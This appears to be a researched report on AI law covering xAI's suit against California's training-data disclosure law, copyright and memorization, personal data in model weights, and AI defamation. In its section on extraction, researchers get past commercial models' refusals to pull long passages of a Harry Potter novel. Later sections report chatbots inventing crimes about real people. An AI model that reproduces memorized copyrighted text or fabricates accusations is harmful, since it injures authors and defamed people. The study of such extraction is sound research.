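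To get a preliminary injunction, xAI had to show that it would probably win. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) goes through Judge Bernal's order claim by claim. xAI established that it could sue, partly because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Bernal as finding only "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on the merits, which did not meet the standard for an injunction.

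### When forced disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be such property. Monsanto had given a federal agency pesticide test data. Disclosing the data could be a taking if the company had submitted it while a statute promised confidentiality, but not if it had submitted the data after Congress changed the statute, because Monsanto then knew the terms. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the outcome depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect secrecy when it developed the information.

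Under this test, xAI's claim is probably stronger for its older models than for its newer ones. The company released Grok-1 in November 2023, before the bill existed, and Grok-2 in August 2024, a month before the governor signed it. AB 2013 covers both because it applies to models released since 2022. Grok-3 and Grok-4 came out in 2025, when xAI already knew that California would require disclosure. However, rivals presumably have the least to learn from the older models.

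In its January filing, *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI tries to avoid this difficulty by calling the disclosure a "per se" taking. Courts use that category for outright seizures and physical invasions, regardless of what the owner expected. xAI argues that a trade secret is property because its owner has the right to exclude others from it, and that publication ends that right.

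Bernal did not have to choose between these theories, because xAI had not shown that it had a trade secret. Ninth Circuit precedent requires a company to describe its trade secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. In its complaint, xAI conceded that AI companies' datasets overlap but argued that the differences matter. It did not allege that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bernal objected to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), though he accepted that information about datasets could in principle be a trade secret.

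A company can hardly describe its trade secrets in a public complaint, but courts let parties file such details under seal. xAI itself cites an order that protected OpenAI's training data in a copyright case. xAI could therefore fix this part of its case later if it has specific secrets to describe.

### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment protects the choice to stay silent, even about facts. A state can override that choice, but how much it must prove depends on which of three tests the court applies.

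| Test | Where it applies | What the state must show | Who favors it here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that compel particular content | A compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Laws on commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Bernal applied it |
| *Zauderer* test | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures about goods or services | The rule is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | California's supporters |

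The most lenient test comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe court costs.

xAI argues for strict scrutiny because AB 2013 dictates what it must talk about and, it says, discriminates by viewpoint. As evidence of the second point it cites the exemptions for security, aircraft and defense systems, and a legislative analysis that mentions data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal found that this phrase came from a labor federation's advocacy, not from the statute or a legislator. Sokhansanj considers the argument from the exemptions weak too, and it is hard to see what opinion an exemption for aircraft software favors.

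Still, Bernal started closer to xAI's position than the result suggests. AB 2013 makes companies address the public directly. Under *Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision on drug-price reporting, that normally calls for strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between competing models, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. He did not believe xAI's claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. But he found too little evidence to say whether the law requires more disclosure than necessary, and xAI's best chance is probably to argue that it does.

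On appeal, xAI argues that commercial speech means speech that proposes a transaction, and that the company has no economic motive to publish this information. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) responded on 22 July in an amicus brief (a filing by a non-party), submitted with 28 scholars and civil-society groups. The brief points out that tobacco sellers have no economic motive to disclose health risks either, and asks the court to apply *Zauderer*, which the Ninth Circuit has already used outside misleading advertising. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief filed that day, which also argues for relaxed review of laws that require accurate product information.

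xAI's most useful precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit sided with another of Elon Musk's companies. California had required social-media platforms to report how they moderated categories such as hate speech, and the court held that such reports would reveal opinions on contested subjects. A count of data points reveals no opinion. The two items in AB 2013 that deal with purposes come closer, since developers must explain how their data serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sees no controversy in why developers clean data. That is true of removing duplicates, but a company that filters out pages it considers extremist might have to explain a judgment that many people would dispute.

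In a related case, the Ninth Circuit on 9 November let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked reporting of indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* records that business groups had challenged those laws under the First Amendment. The split suggests that the court may judge disclosures item by item. If it did so with AB 2013, the requirements to disclose datasets' sources and sizes would look safer than the requirement to disclose their purposes. At the xAI argument on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

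### How high is "high-level"?

xAI complains that it cannot know whether a summary must be "100 words or 100 pages". The statute does not define "dataset" or "data point", and its twelve items are only a minimum, since the summary must include them but is "not limited to" them. The complaint asks whether a developer may give "the Internet" as a source or must name, for example, the Library of Congress, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*.

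Bernal noted that xAI uses the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty, and that an open-ended list can still give fair warning. He did not decide whether the law covers systems a company licenses from others, because xAI did not allege that it licensed any. His reasoning answers the objection to "dataset" better than the objection to "high-level", which the statute also does not define.

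California's lawyers tell the Ninth Circuit that the law requires only general descriptions. This helps them against the trade-secret claim, since a general description is unlikely to reveal a secret. But if the attorney general later pursued a company over a very short summary, the company could quote the state's own brief. The state's narrow reading may save the law but require little more than developers have already posted.

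xAI has the opposite difficulty. Its trade-secret claim needs the law to demand detail, while its vagueness claim is that nobody can tell how much it demands. The two can be reconciled if fear of enforcement would push a careful company to reveal too much. So far, though, xAI has posted a general summary and no one has penalized it.

### Who would use the information

xAI says that developers compete partly by finding data that others lack. Many may train on court websites, for example, while a few also use less obvious sources such as Justia, a legal-information site. If a rival learned of the additional source, it could get the same data without the cost of discovering that they help. The amount of data and the cleaning methods would likewise show what xAI thinks works. The company restricts employees' access to its datasets by role and for limited periods, which supports its claim to have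 kept them secret.

xAI also doubts that the summaries would help users, who care how well a model performs and can read test results in the documents it already publishes. AB 2013 covers models that few people use any more, which is hard to justify as shopping advice. This is a fair criticism of the law's reach, though it doesn't show that the information is useless for current models.

Jacqui Irwin, the legislator who wrote AB 2013, said that the documentation would let consumers "compare competing systems and services", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. Bonta calls such disclosure "classic commercial speech" in a brief summarized in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology gives examples of concerns that performance tests would not cover. A parent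 may want to know whether a chatbot was trained on a dataset known to contain child sexual abuse material, and a company buying AI may worry about liability for the data used to train it. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the advocacy group CAIDP, adds that removing certain data is probably the best way to keep AI from helping with weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done so.

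Courts relax their scrutiny of commercial speech mainly to benefit buyers. The state's defense is therefore stronger when it argues that the summaries inform customers than when it argues that they help novelists and illustrators, who may want the information more than anyone.

California's supporters also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general accepts these summaries, xAI would have to show why complying would harm it more than it harmed them. The comparison is persuasive against the claim that any compliance destroys secrets, but less useful for judging what a stricter attorney general could demand. OpenAI's summary names only broad categories of data, so rivals and most customers would learn almost nothing from it.

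### Would a supplier's name or a size range reveal a secret?

Suppose a developer finds that its model repairs industrial machines much better after training on 30 years of service manuals, licensed from a small publisher under a confidential contract. If the developer has to name the publisher, rivals can approach it for the same manuals. The name could well be a trade secret, since it has value because others don't know it and the contract keeps it confidential. The research institute LawAI observes that such "nuts and bolts" details are easier to claim as secrets than general descriptions.

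The developer could write "technical manuals licensed from publishers", which tells rivals what kind of data to look for but not which publishers supplied it. That probably counts as a high-level summary of "sources or owners", and it would still tell a customer whether the developer paid for the material. If the publisher has already announced the deal, its name is not a secret. xAI argues in its reply brief that a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals, so on its reading even the general phrase could be a problem, but a court would want evidence that the hint had value.

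A size range reveals less. AB 2013 allows general ranges, and knowing that a model was trained on between 10 and 20 trillion tokens would hardly help anyone copy it. Separate ranges for each kind of data would reveal more. If a developer disclosed a total of 15 to 20 trillion tokens, including 3 to 5 trillion of code, a rival could work out that code makes up between 15% and 33% of the training data. xAI says that the balance of different data is among its most valuable secrets, which is more plausible than the same claim about the total would be.

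Cleaning methods can be handled in much the same way. Nearly every developer removes duplicates, so disclosing that step reveals little, but the exact rule for deciding which pages are good enough to keep may have taken months of experiments. The statute requires developers to say whether they cleaned the data and for what purpose, which they can do without revealing the rule.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compares the summaries to ingredient labels and notes that xAI made the same comparison at the district court hearing to support its trade-secret claim. The comparison can help both sides. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), which xAI cites, a federal appeals court held that Massachusetts could not make tobacco companies reveal the ingredients of each brand, because this would take their trade secrets. Food labels, however, list ingredients without giving a recipe, and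 US rules let manufacturers write "natural flavors" instead of naming each one. If "high-level" means what it seems to mean, AB 2013 is closer to the food label rules than to the Massachusetts law.

### What a ruling would mean for similar laws

The Ninth Circuit is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief. If California wins, xAI can return to the district court, where Bernal has paused the case, and offer evidence about its own datasets. The test the judges choose may matter more than who wins. States could defend most factual disclosure laws fairly easily under *Zauderer*, but under intermediate scrutiny, challengers could object that any required item asks for more than consumers need.

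According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a ruling that AB 2013 fails strict scrutiny would put nearly any disclosure law at risk, whether or not it concerns AI. Sokhansanj writes that xAI's theory would call into question laws including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as well as financial and environmental rules.

A legislature could more easily fix the law if judges struck it down on one of the other two claims. If they found a taking, the legislature could exempt trade secrets or cover only future models. If they found the law too vague, the legislature could adopt a fill-in template like the European one. Lawfare nevertheless expects the takings argument to return, because regulators often rely on disclosure.

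New York's training-data bill repeats California's wording, including the phrase "high-level summary", so a developer could bring the same three claims against it. But New York is in the Second Circuit, which is not bound by the Ninth Circuit's rulings and has upheld warning labels on products containing mercury under the lighter test. The New York measure could therefore survive even if California's did not, unless the Supreme Court settled the question for both. In July, a request to stay the *Stolfi* decision was pending before the Supreme Court.

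New Mexico's HB 60 would have avoided most of the takings dispute by letting developers withhold trade secrets. The exemption would not have resolved the other two claims, because HB 60 also compelled speech and asked for a "high-level summary". It would also have greatly reduced disclosure. HB 60 required developers to disclose their data sources and cleaning methods, but xAI regards its own as trade secrets, and any developer that took the same view could have withheld them. The developer would have owed consumers a notice, but this would not have helped much because they could not have checked its reasons.

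SB 53 makes a similar trade-off by letting developers redact secrets from their published safety documents, which Sokhansanj calls a "safety valve". Giving the full answers to a regulator and letting it decide what to publish would sacrifice less. The Oregon law in *Stolfi* works roughly this way. Drug makers report to a state agency, which publishes the information unless it is a confidential trade secret. Because HB 60 kept developers' filings confidential, New Mexico could have required them to tell its Department of Justice what they withheld from customers.

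## Copyrighted works and personal data in training, weights and outputs

A novelist who learns from a dataset summary that a developer trained on their book still doesn't know whether the developer broke the law. The developer copied the book when it collected and processed the training data, the model's weights may hold some of the text, and the model may reproduce passages for users. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, note that some American lawsuits concern only one of these kinds of copying and others concern all three. A court can rule differently on each. A filter may be enough to stop infringing outputs, but if the weights contain an infringing copy, a judge could in principle order the developer to destroy the model.

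### Copying for a tool that writes nothing

Copying for training raises legal questions even when the AI is not generative. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, the first American appeals court to decide whether such copying can be fair use did so in a case about a legal search engine. The search engine, built by the start-up Ross Intelligence, let lawyers type a question in plain language and returned relevant passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which are free of copyright.

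Ross trained the software on labelled examples, much as a vendor trains a résumé screener. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, with the passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. To save effort, the memo writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service, place above each opinion. For 2,243 headnotes, the trial court found the question so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

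The Third Circuit upheld that ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. The headnotes were creative enough for protection, and Ross had used them for a very similar purpose to compete directly. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms switched to Ross.

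The case was only about training, as copyright disputes over task-specific AI generally are. Nobody complained about the tool's answers. In its own statement of the issue, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, Ross described a search engine that "produced only non-infringing outputs".

Campaigners on both sides still consider what the ruling means for chatbots. Madigan (2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, a group for rights holders, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, Authors Alliance (2026) objects that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. This objection has some force, since Westlaw instructed its editors, in its guidelines, to generally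 follow the language of the opinions they summarized.

*First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) distinguishes the Ross case from the lawsuits against chatbot developers on the grounds that Ross's AI was not generative, that headnotes involve little creativity and that Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner. These differences don't all help the same side. A novel has stronger protection than a headnote, but a chatbot is a less obvious substitute for a novel than one legal search engine is for another.

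### How courts have applied fair use

Fair use lets people copy protected works without permission in some circumstances. American courts weigh four factors:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it gives the work a new purpose or meaning;
- the nature of the work, with more protection for fiction than for factual writing;
- how much of the work the user copied; and
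- the effect on the market for the work.

Courts have no formula for combining the four fair use factors. In the Ross case, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, decided two factors for each side, and Thomson Reuters won because the first and fourth favored it. Those two also dominate the disputes over generative models, whose developers normally copy whole works.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled in cases about such models within two days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was highly transformative. The authors complained that the model would help people produce competing books, and Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of print books that it had bought. But he held that it was not fair use for the company to download more than seven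 million books from pirate sites for a permanent library, even if it later trained models on some of them.

Anthropic settled before trial for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. American law allows statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest awards reserved for willful infringement, so a jury could have awarded from $360 million to $72 billion. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. It covers past conduct, leaves claims over outputs open and lets Anthropic keep its models. The settlement amount reflects how Anthropic got the books, so it is a poor guide to what a license to train on them would cost.

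In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer but thought that training without permission would often be illegal. His main concern was market dilution, in which a model floods the market with books that compete with the originals without copying their words. He rejected the comparison between training a model and teaching schoolchildren to write, because teaching does not enable one person to produce countless competing works. The thirteen authors who sued lost largely because they offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) notes that the US Copyright Office has raised the same concern.

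| Case | Product | Was the training fair use? | Market effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Legal search engine | No | Direct competition with Westlaw |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Claude | Yes, but keeping a pirated library was not | Competition from new books does not count |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Llama | Yes, on the evidence presented | Dilution could count, but the authors did not prove it |

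The Third Circuit's ruling does not settle the disagreement between Alsup and Chhabria. It doesn't bind courts in California or New York, and it concerns a company that set out to replace the product it copied from, a situation neither judge had to consider. The same court was more favorable to copying in April 2026, when it found in *ASTM v. UpCodes* that a website probably made fair use of building standards that governments had written into law, even though it republished them word for word. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, the deciding factor was the owner's failure to prove that the website had taken its market. Evidence of lost sales seems to explain these results better than the technology does, and authors who sue a chatbot developer would be wise to collect it.

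Outputs played little part in the San Francisco cases. The *Bartz* plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, and in *Kadrey* nobody could get Llama to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. The New York Times made outputs central when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, attaching 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long stretches of its articles. OpenAI answered that the newspaper had manipulated the model by feeding it parts of the articles and trying many times. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims proceed, including the claim that OpenAI is responsible for infringement by its users.

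The effort needed to extract a passage from a model could therefore matter in court. If an ordinary question is enough, some readers may cancel their subscriptions. If it takes thousands of attempts, the newspaper has probably lost few sales, though the passage may still be in the weights.

### How researchers measure memorization

A model has memorized a text if the text is stored in its weights in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce that text. Researchers usually prove memorization through extraction. They take 100 tokens from a book, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Cooper puts 50 tokens at about 37 words, which is too long a match for coincidence to be a reasonable explanation.

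A single attempt can mislead, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculated the probability that a model would produce the whole continuation. This is the product of the probabilities it gives to each correct token in turn:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The product shrinks quickly. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 99%, p is 60%, but at 90% it is only about 0.5%, and at 80% about 1 in 70,000. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They could calculate p without generating any text because they worked with models whose weights anyone can download.

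They then repeated the test every ten characters through each book, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages over random samples of training data, which are of little use to a court that has to decide whether a developer copied a particular book.

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorized most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it produced an almost perfect copy of the whole book. These findings count against developers' claim that weights contain only statistical correlations, and also against plaintiffs' claim that every model is a giant copying machine. Cooper and colleagues point out that they also make class actions harder, because a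 model may have memorized one class member's novel and nothing by another.

#### Models behind a company's safeguards

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies' filters and refusal training prevent extraction. In August and September 2025 they tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models. They gave each model a few words from a book's opening and asked it to continue. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book. They counted only blocks of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order.

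The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest block, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with the opening request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers got around their safeguards, and GPT-4.1 refused again at the end of the first chapter. Its low score is therefore evidence of better safeguards, and doesn't show that its weights contain less of the book. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking.

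Harry Potter is also an extreme case. Most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book, and the researchers mainly chose books that Llama was already known to have memorized. As a check, they tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, and recovered none of it. All four models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

A score of zero does not rule out infringement. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote its own version of the scene with the same characters and much the same events. No matching block of text was long enough to count towards the score. But copyright can protect distinctive characters and detailed plots as well as exact words, so a lawyer would want to read the output and not only the score.

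#### A disputed result

Another 2026 study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported much more dramatic results. It fine-tuned three leading models on some books and reported that they could then reproduce up to 85–90% of other books. Cooper argues that the method behind this figure is invalid. The study counted any run of five matching words, pooled matches from 100 outputs for every excerpt, and prompted the models with detailed summaries of the text they were supposed to recall. A capable model could produce many such matches by following the summary.

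The study's own figures support this criticism. In 24 of its 243 tests, the study reported that a model had reproduced 20% to 51% of a book, although no single output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was meant to reproduce. The study did not test the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how many matches arise by chance.

Cooper co-wrote both of the other studies and so has an interest in their stricter standard, but these objections don't depend on that. Cooper also doesn't deny that fine-tuning can bring out memorized text. The study's longest passages, up to about 460 words, are too long to have been reproduced by chance. Cooper published the critique because people planning lawsuits had asked about citing the 85–90% figure.

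Even real extraction does not prove that an author lost sales. Cooper estimates that the disputed experiments cost at least $11,500 for one of the three models, and they yielded scattered fragments that nobody could put in order without owning the book. Extracting three quarters of a Harry Potter novel cost $2.44, less than the price of a paperback, but few readers want a novel with a quarter missing. The argument about lost sales is probably stronger for news articles, since a few accurate paragraphs may be all a reader wants.

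### Whether the model itself is a copy

If a model has memorized a book, its weights may legally be a copy of that book, even if no one extracts the text. This matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because everyone who downloads them would receive a copy. Cooper and colleagues note that American courts can order the destruction of infringing material, as they have with bootleg DVDs, and could do the same with a model. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich, ruling a week apart, gave apparently opposite answers on whether a model's weights can be such a copy.

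The English case was *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, but held that it must at some point have contained a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had.

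GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. According to the editorial headnotes to *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), the Munich Regional Court I reasoned that a judge can establish memorization by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt. It also reasoned that the memorized lyrics are a reproduction because they are physically fixed in the model and people can perceive them indirectly.

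The Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI could not rely on the European exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyze them. As Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, the court applied the exception to copies made while preparing training data, but not to training the model itself.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because training it in Britain would have infringed, not that the weights contained reproductions of its photographs. GEMA did claim that the weights contained reproductions, and had outputs to prove it. The English judgment is therefore weak authority for the idea that no model ever contains a copy. The Munich approach fits the extraction experiments better because it is applied to particular works, and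 an author whose book the model had not memorized would get nothing under it.

Neither ruling is final. Getty won permission to appeal in December 2025, and *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the German case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. LG München I (2026) ordered Suno to stop storing five songs and the chorus of a sixth in Germany "in the form of parameters", with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order mattered in practice because copies of the model were on servers in Germany, close to its users.

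GEMA's evidence against Suno was less simple than its evidence against OpenAI. Its staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but not the melody. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", but only four times for "Mambo No. 5". Each entry produced two recordings. GEMA said that it had picked the most striking result for each song and that other attempts had also infringed. Without knowing how many of the 352 recordings of "Atemlos" resembled the original, one can't tell how likely an ordinary user was to get a recording that did. But even one recording with a closely matching melody is some evidence that the model had memorized it, since the lyrics alone don't determine a tune.

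The court also judged Suno's training, which took place in the United States, under American law. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), it held that the training was not fair use. Suno had bypassed a technical barrier against downloads to copy recordings from YouTube. A German court's view of fair use does not bind American judges, but developers with customers in Germany can't ignore it.

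### Whether weights contain personal data

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it also matters whether a model's weights contain personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person, including facts that copyright does not protect. If they do, everyone who stores the model needs a legal basis for doing so, and the people concerned may ask for access, correction or erasure.

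Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns them into mathematical relationships, which in the authority's view no longer contain information about any particular person. Storing a model would then fall outside the GDPR, and people could exercise their rights only over the system's inputs and outputs. A company could lawfully use a model even if its developer had broken the law in training it.

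The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different position that December in its Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract the data directly from the model, or obtain them through queries, even by accident, is insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the developer must be able to document its claim that the model is anonymous. If the model is not anonymous, unlawful training may also make its later use unlawful.

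The board's test is better. Llama 3.1 70B also learned Harry Potter as tokens and could still recite it, so breaking text into tokens does not by itself remove the content. Hamburg's conclusion may still be right for most people, because models memorize text more readily when it occurs many times in the training data, and a private person's address may occur only once.

The methods used for books are little help in deciding which people are affected. The usual threshold of 37 words would miss nearly all the personal data that matters, since an address, for example, is much shorter. With a lower threshold, a correct answer might be a guess. If a chatbot gives the right birth year for a schoolteacher, it may have memorized the year or inferred it from the date of the teacher's degree. A researcher could measure how often the model guesses correctly by asking the same questions about people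 who are not in the training data, but would need to know what the data contain.

Simple task-specific models rarely raise the problem. The credit-scoring model with 31 numbers is too small to store the records of 50,000 borrowers, although the lender still holds those records and must protect them.

A 2024 amendment to California's privacy law, AB 1008, provides that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. This is close to the European board's view, since both depend on what people can get out of the model.

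### What erasure could mean

Someone who asks a bank to erase an old address expects the bank to delete a line in a database. A model has no such line, because each fact depends on many weights and each weight contributes to many facts. A developer has several options, none of which is equivalent:

- It can remove the data from its training files. This helps with the next model and leaves the current one unchanged.
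- It can filter the outputs. The information stays in the weights.
- It can train the model further to stop it from producing the information, which researchers call unlearning. This is cheap, but it is hard to prove that the information has gone, and later fine-tuning may bring it back.
- It can train a new model without the data. This is the most reliable method and by far the most expensive.

Retraining the credit-scoring model takes minutes. Retraining the $280 million model in the earlier example for one person would be unreasonable, and developers receive many requests. The GDPR sets no cost limit on the right to erasure, but under the European board's opinion, authorities should act proportionately. They may order a developer to erase part of a dataset or, in serious cases, the model itself. The US Federal Trade Commission has already ordered the deletion of task-specific AI. In 2021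 it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition algorithms built on its users' pictures.

Filters can also block too much. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

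If a model runs only on the developer's servers, a regulator could reasonably accept a narrow filter now and cleaned training data for the next version. If the developer has published the weights, a filter on its own website doesn't affect copies on other people's computers, so the developer has to remove sensitive data before training.

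## False statements, harmful conversations and imitations of real people

A chatbot that gives the wrong birth date for someone may breach data-protection law, but it probably does them little harm. If it falsely tells an employer that the person went to prison for fraud, they could lose a job. Models have also given dangerous replies to vulnerable users and produced convincing imitations of people who never used them. American courts have mostly used libel law for the false accusations and product-liability law for the injured users. Legislators have written new statutes to deal with the imitations.

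### What the victim of a false accusation must prove

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a roofing company, and it answers that the state is suing the owner for fraud, when no such lawsuit exists. To win a defamation case in a typical American state, the owner must prove that the answer was a false statement of fact about them, that at least one other person received it (lawyers call this publication), that the defendant was at fault, and that the answer caused damage.

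When an AI system makes a false accusation against someone, a court may still ask whether a reader would take it as fact. OpenAI won partly on this point in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it wrongly reported that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* explains that the journalist knew ChatGPT invented things and had seen OpenAI's warnings about it. The model's information also ended before the lawsuit began. The journalist found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The court held that a reasonable reader in that position would not have believed the accusation without checking it.

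Such warnings probably aren't enough by themselves to defeat a claim, though Technology & Marketing Law Blog observes that lawsuits of this kind have no future if they are. The Georgia court also relied on what this journalist knew, and someone looking for a roofer may know much less. In a similar case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Delaware judge Meghan Adams (2026) declined in July 2026 to consider Google's warnings at an early stage, because nothing before the court showed which users had seen which warning.

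A Munich court had gone further in May, in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Connor, reporting for the German broadcaster DW, the judges called the overview "a self-contained statement" and found that readers got no sign that it was unreliable. PPC Land (2026) describes the ruling as a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating certain claims about two publishing companies. Google said it would appeal.

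#### Who read it

Publication is harder to prove against a chatbot than against a newspaper, because a chatbot answers one user at a time. If only the roofer saw the accusation, there was no publication. The plaintiff in the Delaware case, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI made between August and October 2025, most of which describe invented crimes or sexual misconduct. Starbuck says that two people asked him about such claims in person, and that the AI reported giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

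Google replied that Starbuck could not claim the AI's statements were habitually false and also rely on the number it gave him. Adams let the allegation stand, because at this stage a Delaware plaintiff need only show that success is possible. The number is probably also made up, since a language model normally has no access to other people's conversations. But Google may well have records of those conversations, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

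#### Who was at fault

A private person suing for defamation usually has to show negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A model has no state of mind that a court could examine, so the court has to consider what the people responsible for the model knew and did.

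Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a product that it knew would make mistakes. The court answered that this argument would make OpenAI liable no matter how careful it was. Walters had not shown what a careful developer would have done differently, and had not challenged the expert who called OpenAI's precautions industry-leading. Technology & Marketing Law Blog points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court judges it.

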